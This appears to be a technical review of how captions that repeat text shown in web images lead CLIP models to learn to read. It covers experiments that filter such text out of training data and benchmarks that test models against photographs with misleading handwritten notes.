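Writing is also common in the images of a larger collection, 1.1 billion image-caption pairs that Cao and colleagues assembled mostly from a web crawl by Apple, with none from LAION. Their text detector found writing in about 40% of the images, but they don't report how many captions repeated it.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for watermarks in CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs that DataComp started from. They checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks in 106, or 11%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In a random sample of 1,308 images from LAION-5B, they found watermarks in 13%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Watermarks are a poor guide to parrot captions, because there is little reason for a caption to repeat the name of a stock-photo agency.

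CommonPool offers some indirect evidence that raw web captions are enough for a model to learn to match spelling. Lin and colleagues tested two models trained on unfiltered parts of it, the first with 128 million pairs and the second with 1.28 billion. The test used word images, which show only a rendered word on a plain background. The average CLIP score between a word image and the same word in typed form was 0.268 for the first model and 0.338 for the second, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Comparisons between models are rough because each has its own typical score for unrelated pairs. Still, the second model's score is hard to explain unless it had learned to match spelling, and no CLIP model had selected its training data.

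Of the public datasets, MetaCLIP's is probably the most similar to OpenAI's, so a census of its image-caption pairs would be the closest substitute for a census of OpenAI's. Xu and colleagues at Meta rebuilt OpenAI's list of 500,000 queries from its published description and used it to select pairs from Common Crawl. The method uses only the caption, so it cannot directly favour pictures that contain matching text, but it might do so indirectly. The queries include titles of Wikipedia articles, many of which are presumably the names of books, films and companies, and pictures of these often show the name.

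Even a complete count of the repeated words in OpenAI's data would show only how often training rewarded reading. It would not prove that parrot captions taught CLIP to read, or show how many of them CLIP needed to read as well as it does. Answering those questions requires training new models on data with different numbers of repeated words, as Lin and colleagues did with selected parts of LAION-2B.

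## Training CLIP with more or fewer repeated words

Lin and colleagues trained new models on different selections from LAION-2B to test whether parrot captions cause CLIP to read. They used either a ViT-B or a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, and either 3 million or 12 million image-text pairs. For each encoder and dataset size, they kept the training recipe the same and changed only which pairs they selected. They then measured how well each model classified ordinary pictures and how well it read.

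### The effect on classification

The team selected pairs either by whether the text-spotting model found writing in the picture or, among pairs whose pictures had writing, by the repeated-word rate. This rate is the share of caption words that are also written in the picture. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%.

| Training pairs | ViT-B, 3M | ViT-B, 12M | ResNet-50, 3M | ResNet-50, 12M |
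|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| No text in the pictures | 16.2% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| Text in every picture | 5.2% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Text in every picture, caption repeats none of it | 13.2% | 30.2% | 19.3% | 34.9% |
| Same, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 2.9% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Same, at least 80% repeated | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
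| Same, all caption words repeated | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Text in the pictures is unlikely to be harmful in itself, for example by covering the objects, although the first three rows alone would allow that explanation. In the fourth row, every picture contains text but the captions repeat none of it, and the ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs still reached 19.3% accuracy, almost as much as with random pairs. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption's words also appeared in the picture, and to 1.2% when all of them did. Four times as much data barely helped with these fully repeated captions, raising accuracy to 1.7%, but without repeats it raised accuracy from 19.3% to 34.9%.

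Parrot captions also seem to harm the model. In LAION-2B, about 39% of the pictures with text have a caption that repeats none of it, so the set of 12 million pairs with text in every picture should contain about 4.7 million of these non-repeating pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on that set scored 12.9%, while one trained on only 3 million non-repeating pairs scored 19.3%. If parrot captions were merely useless, the model trained on the larger set should have done at least as well. The comparison is rough, since the team used a batch size of 8,192 for the larger sets and 4,096 for the smaller ones. But the result fits Radenovic and colleagues' argument that spotting text can take the place of recognising objects.

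### The effect on reading

Lin and colleagues measured reading with their word-image test, using up to 400,000 common caption words in four combinations of black, white and grey. The model trained only on pictures with text had the highest average score, ahead of those trained on random pairs and on pictures without text.

For the LAION models they show these averages only in a chart, but they give numbers for a rerun with 3 million pairs from CC12M:

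| Training pairs from CC12M | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, word images | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, word images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text in the pictures | 20.6% | 0.121 | 15.1% | 0.096 |
| Random | 20.5% | 0.186 | 14.2% | 0.127 |
| Text in every picture | 16.1% | 0.220 | 11.3% | 0.148 |

With CC12M, reading improves in both designs as the share of pictures containing text rises. Classification accuracy drops much less than it did with LAION, where the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 20.4% to 7.1%. That fits the lower repetition in CC12M. Among pictures with text, an average of 16% of the caption's words also appear in the picture, compared with 28% in LAION-2B.

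It is harder to say whether the models trained without text can read at all. Their scores are above zero, but to tell whether this reflects reading, we would need to compare them with each model's average score between a word image and a *different* typed word. The text spotter also misses some writing, so a little text may have remained in these models' training data.

Raising the rate of repeated words above 30% did not improve the models' performance on word images, whether they were trained on 3 million or 12 million image-caption pairs. Lin and colleagues suggest caption length as a reason. Captions that repeat everything tend to be shorter, so the same number of pairs contains fewer words to learn from.

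Another possible reason is that once an encoder can pick out a caption by two or three of its words, reading the rest hardly lowers the loss. The answer may also lie in a range the experiment didn't test, between captions with no repeated words and captions that repeat at least 30% of their words. LAION-2B's average of 15.4% falls in this range. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a sharp transition in language models, which began to acquire facts from a knowledge-dense dataset once it made up a large enough share of the training text. Reading might likewise rise steeply at low rates of repetition and then level off, but nobody has trained the CLIP models needed to test this.

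Lin and colleagues improved reading further by keeping the pairs whose score from OpenAI's CLIP fell the most in the text-removal test. Models trained on these pairs read word images better than models trained on pairs selected by repeated-word rate. A score can fall this way only if OpenAI's model could use the words, so the method probably favours writing that is legible at CLIP's low resolution. It also passes some of that model's biases on to the new one. Classification again collapsed, with a ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs that lost at least 0.3 when the shared words were removed reaching only 0.5% on ImageNet.

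The team ran a second test on real pictures, using a million image-caption pairs with no text in the image and a million that depended heavily on words shared by the image and caption. Models trained with more parrot captions gave higher scores to the pairs with shared words and lower scores to the pairs without text in the image.

### What else differed between the selections

Choosing pairs by their captions also changes the mix of pictures. In the census of LAION-2B, words printed larger in a picture were more likely to appear in its caption. The pictures whose captions repeat nothing therefore probably include many photographs with a watermark or a small label, while those with full repetition probably include more book covers, posters and slogans. ImageNet consists of photographs of animals and objects, so part of the drop from 19.3% to 1.2% may come from training on fewer such photographs.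 Caption length changes too, and a bare title gives the model less to learn about a scene than a longer description.

The cleanest experiment would keep every picture and change only the captions, deleting the repeated words in one version. Two later studies do part of this by keeping the pictures the same.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP model and a DINO model, which learns without captions, on the same 10 million pictures from DataComp. Both used a ViT-B/16 and did about equally well on ImageNet with a linear probe (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). They then connected each encoder to a language model and asked questions about pictures. On two sets of questions that require reading, CLIP's encoder led by 47.5% to 40.0%. On general questions, and on those about documents and charts, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. Since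 the pictures were identical, the captions must account for the lead in reading. The comparison can't show whether the lead comes from captions that repeat words in the pictures, because it is between full captions and none.

*OpenVision 2* (2025) replaced web alt-text with captions written by a model. This raised the encoder's score by 5.1 points on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, and from 238 to 291 on OCR-Bench. The content of captions clearly matters for reading, but machine-written captions differ from alt-text in many ways, so the result doesn't show which difference helped. It also may not carry over to CLIP, because OpenVision 2 learns by generating captions instead of matching them to images as CLIP does.

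An experiment that removed the captions and varied the pictures suggests that parrot captions don't fully explain CLIP's ability to read. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained DINO-type encoders with 2 billion parameters on web pictures alone, then attached a language model and averaged the scores on four tests of reading text and charts. The encoder trained on all the pictures scored 26.8, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP model of the same size trained on the same data. Training only on pictures containing text raised the score to 33.2, and training only on charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the data, raised it to 40.4, higher than CLIP's.

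An encoder can therefore learn useful features of writing just by training on enough images that contain it. But those features aren't linked to typed words, so the attached language model has to learn the link afterwards. CLIP learns this link during its own training, and captions that repeat the writing in an image are the obvious source.

Lin and colleagues also trained on far fewer pairs than the 400 million OpenAI used, and a model with 1 or 2% accuracy on ImageNet has learned very little about objects, so the size of the effect could be different at full scale. The team reports one figure per condition, with no repeat runs to show how much the figures vary by chance. The table for one set of 12-million-pair runs contains exactly the same figures as the table for the matching 3-million-pair runs, probably because of a copying error. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop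 that appears in two designs and at two sizes. The results are good evidence that changing the training pairs changes how well CLIP reads, but it is less certain how much of this comes specifically from the repeated words.

### When reading appears during training

Lin and colleagues tested finished models, but Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) followed models through training to see when they begin to read, in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*. They trained three ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B, for 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples, where a sample is one image-text pair shown to the model. They saved each model at 32 evenly spaced points during training.

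The test uses 3,000 sets built from captions in NoCaps, a collection of pictures with descriptions. Each set has a caption such as "Person standing in the library by the books", a picture of those words, and a natural picture of the scene. The image generator FLUX.1 drew the words in varied fonts, colours and positions, and the researchers removed any illegible results. The main measure, Recall@1, is the share of word pictures for which the model ranks the right typed caption first. If the model chooses among all 3,000 captions, guessing would succeed about 0.03% of the time. Recall@1 measures reading better than an average score for matching words does, because wrong captions compete with the right one.

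Accuracy on ImageNet improved steadily from the start, but Recall@1 stayed low until around 200 million samples and then rose sharply. At a batch size of 16,384, that is about 12,000 training steps. The timing was similar in all three runs, although 200 million samples is 78% of the way through the shortest run and only 16% of the way through the longest. This suggests the timing of the rise depends more on the amount of data than on the learning-rate schedule. The longest run has a saved model only every 40 million samples, so the timing is approximate.

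At about the same point, the models also began to score a typed caption as more similar to a picture of its words than to the natural picture it described.

Recall@1 eventually passed 70%. When the model had to match the rendered caption to the natural picture instead, recall@1 stayed below 10% for much of training and reached about 10% only after more than a billion samples. A larger model, ViT-L/16, reached about 20%. Park and colleagues suspect that the models mostly match patterns, for instance by detecting a single word without understanding the whole caption. A word like "library" may well be enough to pick out one caption in 3,000.

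The gap between the two tests probably makes the models seem to extract less meaning than they do. As Park and colleagues point out, the contrastive loss compares pictures with texts, never with other pictures. Pictures of words also look alike, which can hide differences due to meaning. Finding a particular photograph from a caption is also harder than finding the caption's exact words, so it would help to know how often the *typed* caption finds the right picture. Even 10% is about 300 times the rate expected from guessing.

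Park and colleagues then tested 114 public OpenCLIP models of many designs, trained on datasets including LAION-2B and Google's WebLI. When they plotted Recall@1 against ImageNet accuracy, the public models and their own saved models formed a similar curve. According to their poster, reading was near chance below about 40% ImageNet accuracy and improved rapidly above it.

### Does CLIP learn meaning before symbols?

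Park and colleagues propose that contrastive training first favours the general meaning of pictures and develops symbol processing later. This account is uncertain because the change may be less sudden than it looks. Recall@1 counts the right caption only when it is ranked first, and all-or-nothing measures like this can make steady progress look abrupt.

A simple model shows how. Suppose the similarities of the wrong captions follow a normal distribution, and the right caption's similarity has the same spread but averages $d$ standard deviations higher. The probability that the right caption comes first among 3,000 is

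$$P(d)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{2999}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single wrong caption scores below $x$.

| Lead of the right caption, $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ranking first | 0.03% | 0.7% | 7% | 30% | 67% | 92% |

The lead grows by equal steps, but the first step would barely show on a graph, while the two steps from 2 to 4 add 60 percentage points. Park and colleagues also plotted Recall@1 against the training loss and found the same pattern, but that changes only the horizontal axis. The underlying ability might also jump, and measuring the right caption's average lead at each saved point would show whether it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes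 that the choice of measure explains some sudden changes in language models, while others remain visible in continuous measures.

The 40% threshold also looks less general given Lin and colleagues' models. Their LAION model trained with text in every picture read best in its comparison but reached only 12.9% on ImageNet. The model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from CommonPool scored not far below OpenAI's CLIP on word images, yet reached only 17.6% on ImageNet. By contrast, their model trained on 100 million pairs without detected text reached 52.6% on ImageNet but only 0.163 on word images. The tests are not equivalent, since matching single words is easier than ranking whole captions. Still, high accuracy on ImageNet does not seem to be enough for reading, and some reading seems possible without it. The threshold may mark how much training a model needs to learn to read when its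 data contain a typical share of text.

The training data could also affect whether reading or ImageNet accuracy improves first. The filter for DataComp-1B kept pictures resembling ImageNet's, which should help a model do well on ImageNet early. The public models learned from other datasets, but reading and ImageNet accuracy both tend to improve with more training, so a common curve doesn't show that one depends on the other.

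Later research on CLIP's training is consistent with CLIP learning to read late, but doesn't establish why. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) found that CLIP relies most on texture in the early epochs and later shifts towards shape. Letters differ mainly in shape, so this alone could delay reading. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained a variant whose individual features are easier to interpret. After 1% of training, most features already responded to both pictures and typed words, though many later changed their meaning. One went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". The early responses support the first half of Park and colleagues' account, that links between pictures and concepts form early, but the study did not test when words in images began to activate those features.

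Reading may come late because it is difficult, which is a simpler explanation than that contrastive training teaches meaning first. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* trained encoders without captions or CLIP's loss, and reading text and charts was the only skill that kept improving from 1 billion to 8 billion samples. Performance on general questions levelled off at 4 billion.

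Repeating Park and colleagues' runs with different shares of parrot captions would help distinguish these explanations. If a model has to learn the meaning of pictures first, reading should begin at about the same ImageNet accuracy in every run. If reading depends mainly on practice with text, it should begin earlier, and at a lower accuracy, in runs with more parrot captions. Each share would need several runs, because the survey of emergent abilities describes language models that differed only in their random seed and still split into two groups.

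## Filtering or masking text in the training data

If captions that repeat words in their pictures help CLIP learn to read, removing such pairs from the training data should weaken that ability. Four teams published filters in 2023 that do this. Lin's and Cao's teams drop every picture in which software detects writing. Radenovic's team drops a picture only if its writing matches the caption, and T-MARS, the fourth filter, drops a picture if little besides its writing fits the caption. Most of the teams built their filters to improve object recognition, and only Cao's team tested whether its models resist misleading words.

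### Dropping every picture with text

After their census of LAION-2B, Lin and colleagues built a text-free subset of it. They first removed all pictures with detected text, which left about 900 million of the original 1,985 million. They then kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high enough rating for visual appeal, and removed near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. Removing the text first helps because a pair can then hardly get a high CLIP score for the writing in its picture.

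They trained a new CLIP model on this subset and compared it with public ones:

| Training data | Pairs | Score on word images | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free subset of LAION-2B | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI's private data | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) | about 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| DataComp's pool, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% | 43.7% |

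The text-free model responds only about half as strongly to word images as OpenAI's model does, although its ImageNet accuracy is well above the roughly 40% at which Park and colleagues' models began to read. Its scores vary about twice as much from word to word as those of OpenAI's model, so it may still recognise some words. The text spotter missed some writing, so some parrot captions remain in the subset.

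The gaps of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet in the table can't be attributed to removing text alone, because OpenAI's model was trained on nearly four times as many pairs as the text-free model, and OpenCLIP's on about twenty times as many. The text rule removed 55% of LAION-2B, and steps unrelated to text then removed 88% of what was left, so a much larger text-free dataset is possible. The comparison with DataComp's unfiltered pool favors the text-free model, since the DataComp model had twelve times as many pairs but they hadn't been cleaned. In the team's smaller runs, which used equal numbers of pairs, text-free data gave better ImageNet accuracy than randomly chosen data.

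Cao and colleagues ran a like-for-like comparison at close to full scale. Their main method removes whole pictures, although their paper's title refers to removing text regions. A text detector called CRAFT flagged about 40% of their 1.1 billion image-text pairs, and they dropped those pairs. As a control, they drew 0.7 billion pairs at random from the full data, matching the size of the filtered set. In a third version, they kept all the pictures but blurred the writing until people could not read it. They trained every model for 340,000 steps, or about 11 billion samples.

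To test the models against misleading text, the team created ImageNet-Atr by adding a wrong class name at a random position in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. For each class, they chose the name that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused it with. The table compares the models' accuracy on the original pictures (clean accuracy) with their accuracy at naming the object in the pictures with misleading text (object accuracy).

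| Training data for a ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI's model | 68.4% | 31.7% |
| OpenCLIP model trained on LAION | 67.0% | 29.4% |

A single misleading word lowered the accuracy of the model trained on all the pairs by 33 points and that of the text-free model by only 2. Part of the 2-point drop may come from the word covering the object. The result held for the larger ViT-L/14, where object accuracy rose from 41.5% with all the pairs to 74.6% without text, again a gain of 33 points. The gain in clean accuracy shrank from 2.1 points in the smaller model to 0.3 in the larger one, and Cao and colleagues expect filtering to help less as models grow.

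Blurring the text worked much less well than filtering. One likely reason is that detectors miss words. If CRAFT finds one word on a poster but misses another, filtering still removes the whole poster, but blurring leaves the missed word legible, and the caption may repeat it. A blurred title also keeps its length and layout, which might help the model match the image to its caption. Cao and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

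This is the strongest evidence that filtering can protect a model, because the control had the same dataset size and training length. However, the test used digitally added words, and a handwritten note in a photograph could affect the model differently. The team also did not measure how much reading ability the filtered model retained.

### Keeping pictures that show more than words

Removing every picture with writing also removes a street scene with a shop sign in the background, even if the caption doesn't mention the sign. The filter from Radenovic and colleagues would keep that picture because the sign doesn't match the caption. But the filter requires at least five matching characters, so it would miss a picture whose only writing is "iPod", even if the caption contains that word. The team inspected the results and found that most failures involved text in languages other than English.

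This text filter is one part of a filtering method called CAT, short for Complexity, Action and Text-spotting. The other parts select captions that describe an action and at least one relation or attribute. Radenovic and colleagues used the filtered data to train a family of models called DiHT, and measured the filters' effects separately with a ViT-B/32 trained on 4 billion samples. Adding the text filter to the caption filters raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.7% to 61.5%, although it removed about a third of the remaining pairs. The gain over unfiltered LAION-2B was only 0.7 percentage points, because the caption filters had lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%. Adding the text filter also improved retrieval on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, where the model ranked the right photograph first for 37.6% of captions, up from 35.9%.

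The team behind *T-MARS* objected that matching text still discards many useful pictures. A photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage", with the caption "vintage wine", can teach a model what a bottle looks like. Their method, whose name stands for Text-Masking and Re-Scoring, tries to keep such pictures:

1. A detector called FAST marks the areas with writing, without recognising the words.
2. The program fills each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
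3. A trained CLIP model computes the CLIP score between the masked picture and the original caption.
4. The program drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

If $m(I)$ is the masked version of picture $I$ and $t$ is its caption, the pair stays when

$$\text{sim}(m(I),t)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the median score over the dataset. A book cover usually scores low once its title is gone, while the wine bottle still matches "wine". The new model then trains on the surviving pictures in their original form, with the text visible.

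The idea came from the team's manual check of 500 LAION pairs. They sorted the pairs by what in the picture matched the caption, and later checked which ones each filter kept:

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, with no text in the picture | 234 | 67% | 99% |
| Objects, with unrelated text | 49 | 71% | 89% |
| Both objects and text | 96 | 48% | 22% |
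| Text only | 103 | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 18 | 29% | 100% |

T-MARS removes nearly all the pairs that match only through their text and keeps more than twice as many mixed pairs as text matching does. But it also discards a third of the ordinary pictures without text, because their captions scored low.

The counts also suggest that T-MARS is not a good way to stop a model from reading. Of the 250 pairs it kept, about 54 (22%) still had text related to the caption, down from 40% before filtering, so the filtered data would still contain many pairs on which reading lowers the loss. Text matching would leave only about 9% in this sample, but it may let much more through in practice. It removed just 14% of pairs in the team's main experiments on LAION, compared with about 35% of the sample. The team did not test any of the resulting models on word images or misleading text.

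A controlled experiment with captioned ImageNet pictures tested which image-caption pairs are worth keeping. The researchers started with 180,000 ordinary pairs, added one type of pair at a time and measured the change in accuracy on ten ImageNet classes. Pictures of the right object helped about equally whether they had no text, unrelated text or the caption's title printed on them. Pairs that matched only through text did about as much harm as pairs with the wrong picture. However, the researchers made the text-matched pairs by printing the title on a random picture of something else. Real book covers or slogans could do less harm because they may not show a competing object.

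### How much T-MARS improves accuracy

DataComp provides a fixed pool of web pairs at several scales, so that teams can compare filters with the same model and training length. The *T-MARS* team ran the two smallest scales:

| Filter | Pairs kept, small | ImageNet, small | Pairs kept, medium | ImageNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 million | 2.5% | 128 million | 17.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 million | 5.1% | 38 million | 27.3% |
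| Text matching | 3.5 million | 5.7% | 34 million | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 2.5 million | 6.4% | 25 million | 33.0% |
| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 2.3 million | 6.5% | 23 million | 33.8% |

The same team made a second filter, C-SSFT, to find mismatched pairs. T-MARS alone gained 5.7 points over filtering by CLIP score. The 6.5-point gain attributed to it in the paper's abstract came from using both filters together. For DataComp, the team used a fixed cut-off of 0.281 for the masked score instead of dropping half the pairs.

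The paper's medium-scale results probably contain a copying error that makes retrieval seem to fall from 32.8 with the CLIP-score filter to 29.4 with T-MARS. For all four older baselines, the retrieval figure is identical to the average over all tests. The paper gives 25.8 as the unfiltered model's retrieval score, while Lin and colleagues report 21.9 for retrieval and 25.8 for the average. At the small scale, retrieval rose from 11.9 to 13.4 with T-MARS.

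On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet without further filtering and 32.5% with T-MARS. Dropping the same share of pairs by ordinary CLIP score, without masking the text, gave 25.7%, slightly below the result without further filtering, so the improvement from T-MARS doesn't come just from stricter filtering.

It is less clear that such strict filtering helps in a full-scale training run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), from the same group, trained models on DataComp's medium pool for between 32 million and 640 million samples. As training got longer, milder filtering began to work better than keeping only the top 20% of pairs by T-MARS score. At 640 million samples, a model sees each pair in the top 20% about 25 times and learns less from each repetition. This amount of repetition is realistic, since OpenAI's CLIP saw each of its pairs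 about 32 times. The paper notes that with a larger pool, milder filtering might take longer to become the better choice. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the model saw each text-free pair about 16 times and filtering still helped.

### What the filters throw away

Some things are hard to recognise without their writing. Lin and colleagues give slogans and brand logos as examples, and Cao and colleagues concede that their model will overlook the title on a book. Filtering or masking text probably also makes packaged products harder for a model to recognise. Text matching removed pairs showing a Sacramento Kings basketball jersey, a pack of guitar picks and a hard soda, which T-MARS kept.

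Lin and colleagues measured this loss with BLIP, a model that can caption pictures and answer questions about them. They trained versions of BLIP on different selections of 3 million LAION pairs, then trained each version further on the tasks used to test it. Even after this further training, the version trained on images without text did worse on tasks that often required reading. One task was to find the right photograph for a caption. On TextCaps, where captions often mention writing in the photograph, the model trained on random pairs ranked the right one first 56.3% of the time, and the model trained on images without text only 31.8%. On COCO, which rarely requires reading, the model trained on images without text did slightly better, with 50.0% against 48.9%. On questions about text in pictures, its accuracy was 13.7%, compared with 15.4% for the model trained on random pairs.

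Keeping images that contain text did not help much when their captions repeated none of it, and the model trained this way scored 38.1% on TextCaps retrieval. At least at this small scale, then, a model learns to use text in images largely from captions that repeat it. Those repeated words can also mislead the model, so a filter cannot easily remove them without weakening its ability to use text.

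Cao and colleagues argue that reading is a separate problem that a system should handle with a dedicated text-recognition model. Such models can be small, so using a separate one is reasonable for a photo classifier. It is less convenient for a system that needs a single set of features for everything in a picture.

The filters also differ in how much computation they need. T-MARS and Cao's filter only need to detect where text is, though T-MARS also has to run CLIP again on each masked picture. Matching text against captions requires recognising the words as well, which the *T-MARS* team estimate takes about ten times as much computation as masking. They also found that recognition often failed on web pictures. Lin and colleagues say the computation needed for text recognition is an obstacle to scaling up their own filter.

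### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Filtering for text in images does not seem to have become standard practice. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists the typical steps for cleaning CLIP-style data as basic quality checks, selecting a language, and removing duplicates and malicious content, none of which targets text in images.

*TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, describes its data pipeline in more detail. The team took pictures from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B and discarded those with very low resolution, severe blur, little texture or an unusual shape. They list no filter for text, but they did replace the web captions. Several models wrote candidate captions for each picture, and the pipeline kept the one that best combined a close match to the picture, a poor match to other pictures and informative wording. This removes the original parrot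 captions, but it may create new ones, since quoting a sign or a title is a good way to distinguish one picture from another. Someone would have to count how often the new captions quote text to find out.

Other teams now deliberately add text. *Multi-label Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning* (2024) introduced an image encoder that learns from groups of similar pictures instead of captions. It did noticeably worse than CLIP on tests that require reading, so the team planned to bring in text-recognition models. *Region-based Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning* (2025) ran text recognition on LAION-2B and another web collection, COYO-700M, using the same kind of software that the 2023 filters used to find pictures to discard. Keeping only results with a confidence above 0.7 produced 50 million pictures with 400 million candidate regions. The encoder,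 RICE, learned to predict the words in these regions.

The chat-style model *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses RICE as its image encoder, partly because RICE reads text well. Users of such models ask about documents, charts and screenshots, so an encoder that ignores text would be a serious handicap. These examples can't show what companies do with private data, but they suggest that demand has moved towards encoders that can read text.

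Training on a larger share of pictures with text need not make an encoder worse at other things. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* trained DINO-type encoders on pictures alone. Keeping only the 50.3% of pictures that contained text raised their average score over 16 sets of questions from 50.8 to 53.4. Scores on general questions went from 72.8 to 73.0, and those on questions about visual details fell by only 0.8 points. In Lin and colleagues' CLIP runs, by contrast, training only on pictures with text more than halved ImageNet accuracy. The two studies used different tests, but they also trained differently, since an encoder that learns without captions cannot lower its loss by matching a word printed in a picture to the same word in a caption.

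## Comparing released models on photographs with misleading notes

Cao and colleagues tested their filtered models on ImageNet pictures with digitally added words. Real notes vary more in handwriting, camera angle and lighting. Four teams have therefore photographed objects next to misleading notes, and one team tested 99 released CLIP-type models on its photographs. Some of those models differ only in how their creators filtered the training data, so the results also provide evidence about what makes models susceptible to misleading text.

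### Four sets of photographs

| Set | Year | Photographs | Objects | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 2022 | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 2022 | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 2025 | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

The Disentangling set comes from *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. It uses only eight words, so a model that does badly on it may be weak against writing in general or just against those eight. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) introduced the PAINT set, which is more varied but has only 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) considered the two sets too small even when combined, so they made RTA-100. Its photographs show objects tagged with the wrong name, such as a dog with a yellow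 tag reading "mouse".

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) still tests defences on all three of these older sets, and adds ImageNet pictures altered by an image-editing model. Like Azuma and Matsui, it reports 171 photographs and 19 objects in the Disentangling set, slightly fewer than the original paper does.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest set of these photographs. Nine people used different smartphones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to one sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word or phrase, such as "taxi" beside a clock. Some of the phrases, like "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car.

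Every SCAM photograph has two edited versions. For NoSCAM, the team painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. A drop in accuracy from NoSCAM to SCAM therefore comes from the writing and not from the paper. For SynthSCAM, they put the same word back in a printed font, matching the colour of the original ink.

### Scoring with two labels

Westerhoff and colleagues give the model only two labels to choose from, the object and the written word. They average the text embeddings of each label over many templates and pick the label with the higher similarity. The result for a photograph $I$ depends only on the sign of the object's lead,

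$$m(I)=\text{sim}(I,\text{object})-\text{sim}(I,\text{word}).$$

Guessing would give 50%, and a score below 50% means that the word beats the object more often than not.

This task is much easier than ordinary classification, since a model can tell a clock from a taxi even if it can't tell one from a kitchen timer. One small model in the survey reached 88.1% accuracy on the clean photographs but only 17.6% on ImageNet, so high clean accuracy on SCAM doesn't show that a model recognises objects well.

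The PAINT evaluation also used two labels, but Azuma and Matsui let the model choose among all the objects and tags in a set. With more than two labels, a model can make a mistake unrelated to the writing, so Liu and colleagues report a text confusion rate, the share of pictures for which the model names the written word, separately from object accuracy. With only two labels, these figures always add up to 100%.

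Scores from the two methods can be close, but they are not interchangeable. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Azuma and Matsui report an average of 46.8% over the three older sets, while Westerhoff and colleagues, using two labels, report 52.7% on PAINT and 51.4% on RTA-100. The comparison is rough because the average also includes the Disentangling set.

### Results for 99 models

Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and printed ones by 36. The models vary widely around that average, even when they have the same design:

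| Image encoder | Training data | Clean accuracy | Object accuracy, handwritten | Object accuracy, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 98.6% | 58.7% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 99.1% | 68.4% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

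OpenAI's models did much worse than the others at every size. The SigLIP models did well, but they differ from CLIP in both loss and training data. Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the effects of loss and data by comparing SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same captions, which averaged 75.8% and 69.0%. Each average covers only two models, and nearly all of the difference comes from the larger pair (73.9% against 61.4%). The smaller pair differed by only one point, so it is unclear how much the loss matters.

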